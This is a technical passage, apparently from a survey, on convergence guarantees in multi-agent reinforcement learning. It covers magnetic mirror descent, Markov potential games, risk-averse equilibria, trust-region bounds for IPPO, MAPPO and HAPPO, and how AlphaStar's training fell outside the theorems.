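As in the linear-quadratic games, a pull towards a fixed reference policy stops the cycling but moves the point where the players settle. In one variant of matching pennies, the row player wins 2 if both players show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium both players show heads 40% of the time, and the row player earns 0.2 a round on average. Suppose each player also receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness. With $\alpha=1$, the row player settles on heads 49% of the time, and an opponent who knew this could hold its average winnings to 0.02 a round. With $\alpha=0.1$, it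 settles on heads 41% of the time, and the opponent could hold it to 0.18.

At such a resting point, called a quantal response equilibrium, each player takes every action with a probability that rises smoothly with that action's payoff. Fiegel and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which stronger regularisation speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

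Magnetic mirror descent brings this theory closest to PPO. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of zero-sum games with hidden information, gives its update, which is equivalent to

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\langle Q^{\pi_t},\pi\rangle-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

The first term favours actions with high value. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy $m$, called the magnet, and the third limits how far the policy moves in one update. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t=\pi$ and solving gives $\pi(a)\propto m(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, which is a quantal response. If the magnet is uniform, the second term is an ordinary entropy bonus. The study replaces the third term with PPO-style clipping. Many PPO implementations therefore already contain something like magnetic mirror descent.

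With a fixed magnet, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium and so remains exploitable. The natural remedies are to reduce $\alpha$ during training or to keep moving the magnet to the current policy, but according to the study, neither has a known convergence proof.

Li (2026), in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proves convergence for a related but less practical method. Each iteration computes the exact value of the current pair of policies, then solves a regularised one-shot game in every state to get the next pair. Without regularisation the method can cycle, which has been known for decades. If the regularisation shrinks on the right schedule, the gap falls at least as fast as a geometric sequence, and both players converge to the true equilibrium. The guaranteed rate depends heavily on the discount factor. With ten actions per player, Li's bound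 halves about every 4,100 iterations for $\gamma=0.9$ and every 500,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The method also needs exact values, so the theorem applies to computing an equilibrium of a known game rather than learning one from play.

### Markov potential games

A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentive to change. For every agent $i$, starting state $s$ and pair of policies $\pi_i,\pi_i'$,

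$$V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V^i_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

In a team with one shared reward, $\Phi$ is the team's expected return. In general, an agent's value is $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on what the other agents do.

A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even when every state is a potential game. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. Agent A earns 2 per step in one state, agent B earns 2 per step in the other, and the game changes state whenever their actions differ. Neither agent can affect its immediate reward, so each state by itself is trivially a potential game. But in A's state, A wants the actions to match and B wants them to differ, which is matching pennies again. The paper also describes a Markov potential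 game that contains a zero-sum state.

In the convergence proof, the term that depends only on the other agents' policies disappears when agent $i$ differentiates with respect to its own policy, so agent $i$'s gradient equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. If all agents take a small step at the same time, together they take one gradient step on $\Phi$.

Each step then raises $\Phi$ by at least a constant times the step's squared length. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the shortest of the first $T$ steps has length at most of order $1/\sqrt T$.

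A short step means the gradient predicts little improvement for any agent, and by gradient domination no agent can then gain much by changing its own policy. One of the first $T$ joint policies is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium once $T$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound rises to order $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error can take 64 times as much training instead of 4 times as much.

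The bound for exact gradients also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is $10^{10}$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the joint policies produced during training is good, without identifying which one.

### Faster rates and softmax policies

The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often it comes up, so an agent learns slowly in rare states. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed this weighting. The number of updates is still of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ but no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. They also replaced the table with a linear function of given features, which allows infinitely many states, and proved a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^5$ on the number of samples. A linear function is still far simpler than a neural network, whose features change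 during training.

Ding and colleagues also prove that one optimistic method converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in games with a shared reward. The players don't need to know which kind of game they are in.

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, extend the theory to goals that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting many states or imitating an expert. For potential games of this kind, their bounds are of order $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples from ordinary play, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a simulator that can sample from any chosen state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies a wider class, in which a common function only has to match the agents' incentives approximately.

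Practical programs usually use softmax policies. The gradient of a softmax policy can be close to zero only because the agent rarely takes a good action, as probably happened at (C, C) in the climbing game. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, prove that plain softmax policy gradient still ends at a Nash equilibrium if its parameters converge, but they give no rate. They cite a proof that the method can take exponentially long to converge even with a single agent. Adding a log barrier keeps all probabilities away from zero and restores a rate of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

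### A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor result

All these theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. The climbing game is a potential game, and learners that end at (B, B) with a payoff of 7 satisfy the theorem even though (A, A) gives 11. The proof uses only the fact that no agent can improve alone, which is true at both outcomes.

Chen and colleagues measure this loss by the price of anarchy, which they define as the total value of the policies reached divided by the best possible total. At (B, B) it is 7/11, or 64%. They prove a lower bound on this ratio for a variant of policy gradient in which agents approximate best responses, but such bounds need further assumptions about the rewards. So the theory explains why simple policy gradient converges for a team, but not why the team would perform well at the policies it reaches.

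### Convergence near an equilibrium in general games

Without a zero-sum or potential structure, a theorem can still single out equilibria that attract learners who are already close. Giannou and colleagues call an equilibrium $\pi^*$ second-order stationary if

$$(\pi-\pi^*)^\top\,\mathrm{Jac}(\pi^*)\,(\pi-\pi^*)<0$$

for every other joint policy $\pi$, where $\mathrm{Jac}$ is the Jacobian of the players' combined gradient. Near such a point the combined gradient always has a part that points back towards $\pi^*$. In matching pennies the expression is exactly zero, so the theorem does not apply.

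If the players start close enough to $\pi^*$ and use suitably shrinking steps, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. With gradients from REINFORCE, their expected squared distance from $\pi^*$ after $n$ games is of order $1/\sqrt n$. These results apply to the players' current policies, whereas the potential-game theorems cover only the best policy so far.

For deterministic equilibria, Giannou and colleagues prove an even stronger result, that the players reach the exact equilibrium after a finite number of updates. Each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps and uses the valid policy nearest to that total. Near (A, A) in the climbing game, A earns about 11 more than the next best action, so the total for A steadily increases its lead over the others. Once the lead is large enough, ordinary noise can't reverse it, and the player chooses A with probability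 exactly 1.

This result cannot be extended to global convergence in all games. (A, A) and (B, B) are both deterministic equilibria, so the starting point determines which one attracts the players, and some games also have cycles that attract learners. An unlucky series of samples can also push the players away from any equilibrium, however close they start. The finite-time result is also of little use for StarCraft, where good play has to be unpredictable.

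### Risk-averse players

In February 2026, Zhang and Mazumdar obtained global convergence for general two-player games by changing the players instead of restricting the game. They aim for a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). In a one-shot game with payoff matrix $R_i$, player $i$ maximises

$$\min_{p}\Big[\pi_i^\top R_i\,p+\tfrac{1}{\tau_i}D(p,\pi_{-i})\Big]-\epsilon_i\,\nu(\pi_i).$$

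The player imagines an adversary who replaces the opponent's true policy $\pi_{-i}$ with a worse one, $p$, but incurs a penalty $D$ for deviating from $\pi_{-i}$. A larger $\tau_i$ makes the adversary stronger and the player more risk-averse. The last term rewards randomness, as in a quantal response, with weight $\epsilon_i$.

One of the test games has an inspector and an inspectee. The inspectee earns 3 for complying. Defecting earns 5 if the inspector stays away and 0 if the inspector checks. If the inspector checks 30% of the time, defecting is worth 3.5 on average, so a player who cares only about expected reward defects. With $\tau=1.25$ and KL divergence as the penalty, defecting is worth only 0.96 to a risk-averse player, who therefore complies. The value is this low because the adversary incurs little penalty for pretending that the inspector almost always checks.

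Zhang and Mazumdar analyse a game between four players, the original two and their adversaries. Each player and its own adversary have exactly opposite interests, so the payoffs enter only the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, which produces rotation but no outward push. The inward pull comes from $D$ and $\nu$. With KL divergence and a log barrier, that pull is strong enough to give a unique equilibrium whenever

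$$16\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2>1.$$

The condition doesn't involve the payoffs, so a designer can satisfy it in any game, but it can require a large change in behaviour. If both players have $\epsilon=0.2$, the product $\tau_1\tau_2$ must exceed about 1.56, so two equally risk-averse players each need $\tau$ above 1.25. At that level, the inspectee's estimate fell from 3.5 to 0.96.

The approach extends to Markov games as an actor-critic method in which the actors use larger step sizes than the critic. The critic's current estimates define a one-shot game in each state. The actors take gradient steps towards the RQE of that game, and the critic then moves slightly towards the resulting values. Standard analyses use a fast critic and a slow actor, so that the critic's estimates stay accurate for the current policy and progress comes from the policy gradient. With several learners,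 the gradient may make no progress. In the new method, the actors track the equilibrium of a slowly changing game, and progress comes from the critic, whose update would shrink its error by a constant factor if the actors were exactly at equilibrium. Zhang's algorithm for zero-sum games also changes its values more slowly than its policies.

The distance to the RQE shrinks geometrically with exact updates and constant step sizes. With sampled play, it shrinks until the expected squared error reaches a floor proportional to the critic's step size. This does not contradict the hardness results, because an RQE is generally neither a Nash equilibrium nor a coarse correlated equilibrium. With KL divergence and a log barrier, the critic's error is guaranteed to shrink only if the discount factor is below a threshold. The proof also requires that every policy keep visiting all states and that the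 sampling policies give every action at least a minimum probability.

The experiments use a looser version with neural networks and stored data, and some settings violate the condition for a unique equilibrium. In a pursuit game, the risk-averse method earned an average reward of 36.7 over five runs (standard deviation 2.7), compared with 35.5 (4.9) for MAPPO and 30.2 (9.5) for MADDPG, so the main gain was in consistency. But the prey used a frozen policy and the two pursuers shared their rewards, so this game did not test learning between players with conflicting goals.

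### How AlphaStar's training differed from the theorems

AlphaStar's training broke nearly every assumption behind these theorems.

| Assumption in the main theorems | AlphaStar |
|---|---|
| A table or a linear function of fixed features represents each policy | One neural network computes the policy for all situations |
| Every player sees the full state | A player sees only what its own units see |
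| Rewards are discounted, or the game can end at every step | Rewards have no discount, and a game lasts thousands of steps |
| Every state that matters keeps coming up | Training starts from human play and stays close to it |
| Both players learn by the same rule or by a matched pair of rules | Agents face a changing mixture of current and frozen opponents |

Partial observation is also a problem in SMAC. Independent gradient steps by a team's agents still climb the shared return, so small enough steps still lead towards a point with zero gradient. But gradient domination relies on each agent seeing the state. When agents cannot see it, one of them may still have a better policy available at such a point, so the team may not be at a Nash equilibrium. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) addresses hidden information, but for games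 with decoupled dynamics, whereas units in a SMAC battle constantly affect each other.

The exploration assumptions are far from being met. Zhang's bound requires the players to reach every state under every pair of policies, but two StarCraft players who never build aircraft never reach a state with an air battle. Giannou and colleagues bound the variance of the gradient estimate by $24A^2/(\epsilon\,\zeta^4)$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ the share of random play and $\zeta$ the smallest chance that the game ends at any step. With $A=10^{26}$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\zeta=1/1000$, this is about $2\times10^{67}$. The true variance may be far smaller, but in that case the theorem is not useful for understanding training.

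The step sizes in the proofs are also much smaller than those used in practice. For two agents with ten actions each and $\gamma=0.99$, Leonardos and colleagues use a step size of about $2.5\times10^{-8}$. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, one update changes an action's probability by at most about 0.0005. PPO's clipping allows a change from 0.40 to 0.48, which is 160 times as large.

AlphaStar's main exploiters resemble the fast player in the two-timescale theorem, because they searched for a best response to a main agent. But the theorem requires the fast player to stay close to a best response as the slow player changes, and the exploiters became less successful as training went on.

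AlphaStar's penalty for leaving the imitation policy acted like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. If the theory of that method applied, the penalty would steer AlphaStar to a regularised equilibrium close to human play, which a well-prepared opponent could still exploit. The penalty raised the agent's rating in DeepMind's small experiment. It could have done so by making learning more stable or by preserving human strategies, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

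## Do trust-region bounds explain the success of PPO in teams?

The convergence theorems for teams assume much smaller steps than PPO takes. Trust-region theory might justify the larger steps, because it bounds how much performance a policy can lose when it changes by a given amount, and PPO's clipping roughly keeps that change small. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, argue that IPPO and MAPPO do well as a direct result of limiting policy change. Their experiments show that limiting the change helps, but their theorem can't guarantee any improvement at the usual discount factors.

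### The bound for a single agent

John Schulman and colleagues proved the bound behind TRPO in 2015. If an agent changes its policy from $\pi$ to $\tilde\pi$, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\; J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

In the expectation, states come from play under the old policy and actions come from the new one. $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, where total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities.

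The middle term is the improvement the agent can estimate from old data. The estimate is imperfect because the new policy will visit different states, and the last term is a penalty that covers the worst possible error. The penalty is quadratic because the shift in the states visited and the change of behaviour within each state both grow in proportion to $\alpha$. For small enough changes, a quadratic penalty is smaller than a linear gain, so the bound can guarantee progress.

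How small do the changes have to be? The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the new policy's average advantage comes only from the probability it has moved, and is at most $2\alpha\xi$. The estimated improvement is therefore at most $2\alpha\xi/(1-\gamma)$. It can exceed the penalty only if

$$\frac{2\alpha\xi}{1-\gamma}>\frac{4\gamma\xi\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha<\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

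With $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is $0.01/1.98$, or about 0.005.

PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2 allows much larger changes. Raising an action's probability from 0.40 to 0.48 and lowering the others to compensate changes the policy by 0.08 in total variation, 16 times the limit. The estimated gain is then at most $16\xi$ and the penalty is about $253\xi$, so at best the bound rules out only losses greater than about $237\xi$. If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation can reach 0.1. Keeping it below 0.005 would require a clipping range of about 0.01, and would also require that clipping actually keep the ratios within that range.

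The bound describes the worst case, so a typical update may lose much less than the penalty allows. But the bound doesn't cover PPO as people use it, even with one agent.

### Why separate updates lose the guarantee

The same bound holds for a team if we treat the joint policy as one agent's policy. The agents would then have to optimise it together, with a single ratio for the whole joint action. IPPO and MAPPO instead compute a separate ratio for each agent, as if its teammates' policies stayed fixed.

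The game of multiplied numbers shows what this leaves out. If the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the expected reward changes by

$$\mu_2\Delta_1+\mu_1\Delta_2+\Delta_1\Delta_2 .$$

Each agent estimates only its own term. If the means start at $-0.25$ and $0.25$ and the agents take steps of size $h$ in opposite directions, each agent estimates a gain of $0.25h$, but the product $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ is $-h^2$. The total change is $0.5h-h^2$, so simultaneous updates do harm once $h$ exceeds 0.5, as the full steps of 1 did. The single-agent penalty covers shifts in the states visited, which can't cause this harm because the game has only one state.

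Updating the agents in turn avoids the problem. The first agent moves its mean to 0.75. Because that mean is positive, the second agent raises its own mean to 1.25 instead of lowering it, and the reward becomes 0.9375.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with two actions. Two teammates earn 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose action 0, and $-1$ if both choose action 1. Suppose each chooses action 0 with probability 0.7, for an average reward of 0.75. With such a partner, action 1 earns 1.1 on average and action 0 earns 0.6, so both switch to action 1 at the same time and their reward falls to $-1$. If one switches first, the other does best by always choosing action 0, and they earn 2.

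### HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms, heterogeneous-agent TRPO (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). Both rest on a lemma that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\sum_{m=1}^{N}A^{m}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1},a_m).$$

The term $A^m$ is the change in expected return when agent $m$ fixes its action after agents 1 to $m-1$ have fixed theirs, while the remaining agents follow their current policies. The sum of these terms telescopes to the value of the full joint action minus the value of the state. The lemma therefore holds in every team game, whereas QMIX relies on an assumption about the form of the joint value.

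In the climbing game under random play, the joint action (A, A) has an advantage of 14.4. The row player's term is $-2.9$, because A does badly against a random partner. The column player's term, given that the row player has chosen A, is 17.3.

At each iteration of the exact algorithm, the agents update in a random order. Agent $m$ maximises its expected term, with earlier agents already following their new policies, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. An agent can always get zero by keeping its old policy, so no agent's contribution is negative. These contributions sum to a lower bound on the team's improvement, so the team's return never falls.

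Kuba and colleagues also prove that every limit point of the policies is a Nash equilibrium. Each agent sometimes updates first, so at a limit point no agent can gain more than the penalty by changing only its own policy. The penalty has zero slope at the current policy, while the expected advantage is linear in the action probabilities. If an agent had a better policy, a small enough step towards it would therefore gain more than the penalty, so no agent has one. The theorem doesn't imply that the policies converge, since they could keep moving among several equilibria with the same return.

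Updating in turn doesn't solve the climbing game. The player who goes first still judges A against a partner who plays at random, so it moves towards C. If each player switched fully to its best response at each turn, they would reach (B, B) within three rounds in any order and stay there, with a payoff of 7 instead of 11. *Bridging MARL to SARL* gives a more extreme case, with two equilibria whose payoffs are 1 and 100. Sequential methods aren't guaranteed to reach the better one.

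### From the exact algorithm to neural networks

The proof assumes that all agents observe the full state, that the advantage of every joint action in every state is known exactly, and that every action keeps a minimum probability. The practical algorithms estimate advantages from play. HAPPO gives agent $m$ the ordinary clipped objective, but multiplies the estimated advantage by the earlier agents' probability ratios. If those agents have together made their part of a joint action 20% more likely, an advantage of 2 becomes 2.4. This product can become noisy in a large team. If 26 marines have each raised the probability of their action by 20%, the 27th marine's estimated advantage is multiplied by about 114.

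HATRPO replaces the penalty on the largest KL divergence with a cap on the average one, and the caps used in experiments are too loose for the theorem to guarantee improvement. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theoretical penalty is $39{,}600\,\xi$ times the largest KL divergence. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if the first agent moves by an average KL divergence of $\delta$, its estimated gain is at most $200\,\xi\sqrt{\delta/2}$. This gain can exceed the penalty only if $\delta$ is below about 0.000013. The experiments used a cap of 0.06 on SMAC and caps between 0.0001 and 0.001 on the robot tasks. For a step that reaches the cap, the penalty is at least 69 times the largest possible gain at 0.06 and still almost three times as large at 0.0001.

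In multi-agent MuJoCo, where separate agents control the parts of one simulated robot, HATRPO and HAPPO still did better than IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on every task, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost all tasks, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to its firmer limit on the KL divergence. However, they set that limit separately for each task, while HAPPO, MAPPO and IPPO used the same learning rate and clipping range throughout, so part of HATRPO's lead may come from tuning.

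In two further experiments, on robot tasks with two and six agents, HATRPO did worse when the agents updated in a fixed order instead of a random one, and when they shared weights. Both versions still beat MAPPO. The proof uses the random order, so the worse results with a fixed order are some evidence that following the theory more closely helps.

The StarCraft experiments gave no such evidence. On the three SMAC maps that Kuba and colleagues tried, one of them super hard, every method reached a 100% win rate, including MAPPO, which updates all agents at once. Zhong and colleagues later tested a larger family of sequential methods on six benchmarks. These methods generally did best where agents had different bodies or roles, but on SMAC and SMACv2, HAPPO and HATRPO were only comparable to existing methods or somewhat better. They also give a general template for sequential updates that has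 the same two guarantees and covers methods that reuse old data, but their theory still assumes that every agent sees the full state.

The multi-agent transformer, a successor to HAPPO, applies the sequential idea to play as well as training. One network generates the agents' actions in order, each depending on those before it. *Bridging MARL to SARL* reports that the order can strongly affect performance. Its alternative first generates a shared plan, from which all agents act at once, and trains the whole team as one PPO agent. It beat the transformer and HAPPO-style methods on StarCraft, robot and football tasks, but it needs a central controller that receives every agent's observations during play.

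### What shared weights can cost

HATRPO and HAPPO give each agent its own network, whereas MAPPO normally uses one network for all. Kuba and colleagues show how much a shared policy can lose in principle. Take an even number $n$ of agents who each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. With separate policies the team can earn 1 every time. If all agents follow one policy that picks 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

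$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2},$$

which is largest at $\theta=1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Ten agents would earn the reward in one round out of 512.

The example only works if the agents can't tell themselves apart. If the network also receives each agent's identity number, it can learn a different action for each agent. Zhong and colleagues object that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other when they train one network. On SMAC, where units mostly have similar jobs, the benefit of pooling experience clearly outweighed this interference, and MAPPO did far worse with separate networks.

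### A bound for IPPO and MAPPO

Sun and colleagues tried to prove that agents can improve together even when they update simultaneously with separate ratios. For agent $k$ in a team of $N$, their theorem is

$$J(\tilde\pi_k)-J(\pi_k)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}U_j-\frac{2N\gamma\,\xi D}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s policy change, and $D$ is the sum of all agents' policy changes, measured in total variation and averaged over states. They conclude that IPPO and MAPPO can guarantee steady improvement if clipping keeps $D$ small.

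This conclusion doesn't follow, because the penalty is linear in $D$. By the same reasoning as for a single agent, each $U_j$ is at most $2\xi$ times agent $j$'s change of policy, so the estimated gains add up to at most $2\xi D$. The bracket is therefore at most

$$2\xi D\left(1-\frac{N\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is $99N$ times the largest possible gain, or 495 times for a team of five. Smaller steps don't help, because they shrink the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. The bracket can be positive only if $\gamma$ is below $1/(N+1)$, which is 1/3 for two agents and 1/6 for five. Maximising the lower bound directly would guarantee that performance never falls, as Sun and colleagues note, but at normal discount factors the maximum is at $D=0$, where no agent changes its policy.

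The linear penalty comes from one step in the proof. The error is the shift in visited states multiplied by the change in an agent's average advantage within a state. Sun and colleagues bound the change in average advantage by $\xi$, although it also shrinks in proportion to the policy change. Including this proportionality in the bound would make the penalty quadratic, as in the single-agent case. If the rest of the proof holds, improvement would then be possible when the agents' largest policy changes add up to less than about 0.005. For 27 marines, that is an average of less than 0.0002 each. The theorem also measures every agent's policy change at agent $k$'s local state, although each agent acts on its own local state.

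So the repaired bound would support the qualitative advice that larger teams need smaller individual changes, but it still wouldn't cover the updates IPPO and MAPPO make.

### What the clipping experiments add

Sun and colleagues measured how far policies move. On 2s3z, which has five agents, a clipping range of 0.1 should keep probability ratios below 1.1, but some exceeded 1.2 after many passes over the data. With a range of 0.3, some reached 1.6. Clipping still limited how much the policies changed. In a first update with 100 passes, many more than MAPPO's usual 5 or 10, a range of 0.1 kept each policy's average change, measured by total variation distance, below 0.2. Without clipping, the changes were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. The change summed over the team grew almost in proportion to the number of agents.

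Smaller ranges also gave better results. In one comparison, a range of 0.1 gave the highest returns on all four maps, while ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 soon left the agents at poor local optima, especially on 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m. Yet even with a range of 0.1, the team's total change early in training was between about 0.3 and 0.5 in these tests, 60 to 100 times the limit of 0.005. For the largest teams, Sun and colleagues recommend ranges such as 0.03 to 0.08. On maps with five and eight agents, they warn that a range of 0.01 can make updates too small to improve the policy effectively. The single-agent bound would require a range of about 0.01, and a bound for the whole team would require an even smaller one.

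Clipping the joint ratio is closer to the theory, because one limit covers the whole team. If ten agents each raise the probability of their action by 10%, the joint ratio is 2.6, and with 27 agents it is 13. With a joint range of 0.1, clipping stops the increase when each of the ten agents has raised its probability by about 1%. On the maps with 10 and 27 marines, joint clipping consistently did better than separate clipping with the same range.

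These results are good evidence that limiting the team's total change helps, but they don't show that the bounds explain why. Smaller changes reduce the cross terms between teammates, but they also keep each policy from fitting the noise in one batch of play, which matters for a single agent too. IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally on four maps, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the critic's training matters less than the limit on policy changes. That may be true of SMAC, but in five-player Hanabi MAPPO's better-informed critic gave it a clear lead.

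### Proofs that a team finds the best joint policy

A trust-region bound can at most show that a team keeps improving, and the team can still end at a poor equilibrium. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for a method they call multi-agent PPO. After $K$ iterations with exact updates, the expected shortfall from the best possible return is at most of order

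$$\frac{NB}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{K}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent and $B$ is a limit on the estimated action values.

The method's decisive difference from MAPPO is that the agents choose in a fixed order, and each agent's policy takes the earlier agents' actions as input. In the climbing game, the column player would see the row player's choice and learn to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, for payoffs of 11, 7 and 5. The row player may move towards C at first, while its partner's answers are still poor. But as long as it sometimes tries A, it will eventually learn that A gives the highest payoff. The team then acts as a single decision-maker that picks its joint action one part at a time, like the single controller that found (A, A) in every run.

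*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) supports this reading. Chen and Zhang study plain policy gradient with tabular softmax policies, without clipping or a trust region. If agents act independently, the method reaches a Nash equilibrium, and if enough of them can condition on each other's actions, it reaches the best joint policy. The proof assumes that every state keeps being visited and that the policies converge. So conditioning on teammates' actions can be enough for global optimality, without PPO's limit on policy changes. Chen and Zhang also gradually remove this conditioning during training so that the agents can act independently at the end, but the theorem doesn't cover that procedure.

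Zhao and colleagues need several other assumptions:

- All agents see the full state and share one reward.
- Each policy is a softmax of a linear function of fixed features, not a neural network.
- A KL penalty limits each update, in place of clipping.
- An outside procedure supplies estimates of the action values with a known error.
- The current policies visit the states and actions that the best policy would use often enough, or else estimation errors can grow without limit.

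The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the whole training run, not the last one. The bound also falls slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. For five agents with ten actions each, taking $B=100$ and ignoring constants, the bound falls to 10 after about 58 million iterations.

### How well theorists understand PPO itself

Part of the gap between theory and practice exists even with a single agent. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, February 2026) described the convergence of single-agent PPO as "widely open". Earlier proofs covered altered versions of PPO, or left out the step where it shuffles a batch of data and trains on it several times.

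Döring and colleagues set the link to TRPO aside, because they consider it too heuristic to build theorems on. They treat PPO as ordinary policy gradient with some extra steps on old data. The first step after fresh play follows the true gradient. Later steps follow a biased one, and the bias is at most proportional to the distance from the policy that collected the data. With exact gradients, $C$ batches and $K$ steps of size $\eta$ per batch, the smallest squared gradient during training is at most

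$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CK}+\frac{\eta^2(K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best return, $R$ measures how fast the bias grows and $G$ bounds the size of a step's gradient. Taking ten steps per batch instead of one makes the first term ten times smaller and adds a second term of $28.5\,\eta^2R^2G^2$. Reusing data therefore helps when $\eta$ is small enough. They prove a similar result for sampled, reshuffled data, assuming smooth policies, a critic with bounded error and slightly simplified clipping.

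This argument may explain PPO in teams better than the trust-region bounds do. When teammates share one reward, their separate gradients on fresh data also add up to the joint gradient, and the bias again grows as their policies move away from the ones that collected the data. If the proof extends to that case, it would explain why few passes over each batch and small policy changes help, without requiring every update to improve the return. It would still guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which for neural networks need not be an equilibrium.

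Later in 2026, *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues) added a critic that learns alongside the policy. With suitable step sizes in a tabular setting, its bounds on the policy's gradient and the critic's error shrink like $T^{-2/5}$ after $T$ updates, so halving them takes about 5.7 times as many updates. The analysis assumes that the critic can represent the true values, that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability, and that the KL divergence from the data-collecting policy stays within a budget. Su, Liu and colleagues state that the analysis does not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

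In this analysis, the KL budget limits the policy's movement, while clipping adds a bias proportional to the budget times $(1+1/\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the clipping range. This factor is 36 for $\epsilon=0.2$ and 441 for $\epsilon=0.05$. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) has a similar result for a version of PPO used in control. Near the current policy, clipping adds an error that is at most quadratic in the size of the update, with a constant proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Both proofs bound the error from clipping when updates are small, but they don't establish that clipping keeps updates small.

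Guarantees of reaching the best policy require further changes to the method. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a variant called PPO-Lite when the policy is a softmax of a linear function. PPO-Lite includes a KL penalty, and the proof requires a wide enough clipping range, whereas teams on SMAC learned best with a narrow one.

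## What else could explain the practical success?

Trust-region bounds don't cover updates as large as the ones PPO makes, so they can't fully explain its success. The games people play may be much easier than the worst cases in the theorems. Policies may be able to represent teamwork that value decomposition cannot. Regularisation may stop competing learners from cycling. Or the agents may win while far from an equilibrium. These explanations are compatible, and experiments can test each one.

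### Games in which skill outweighs style

In matching pennies, gradient learners have nothing to improve at, because every strategy that beats one opponent loses to another. In chess, by contrast, a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever opening either of them plays. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy combine such cycles with differences in skill, in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest strategies. It also narrows towards the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything.

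To measure this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues collect a sample of strategies, record which beats which, and compute an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one strategy from the sample. They group the strategies used in that equilibrium into the first cluster, remove them from the sample, and repeat the calculation until no strategies remain. A cluster's place in the order indicates skill, and its size indicates the amount of cycling. For example, if a game has one strategy that beats all the others, three that beat each other in a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, and one that loses to all the others, the clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which form a small spinning top.

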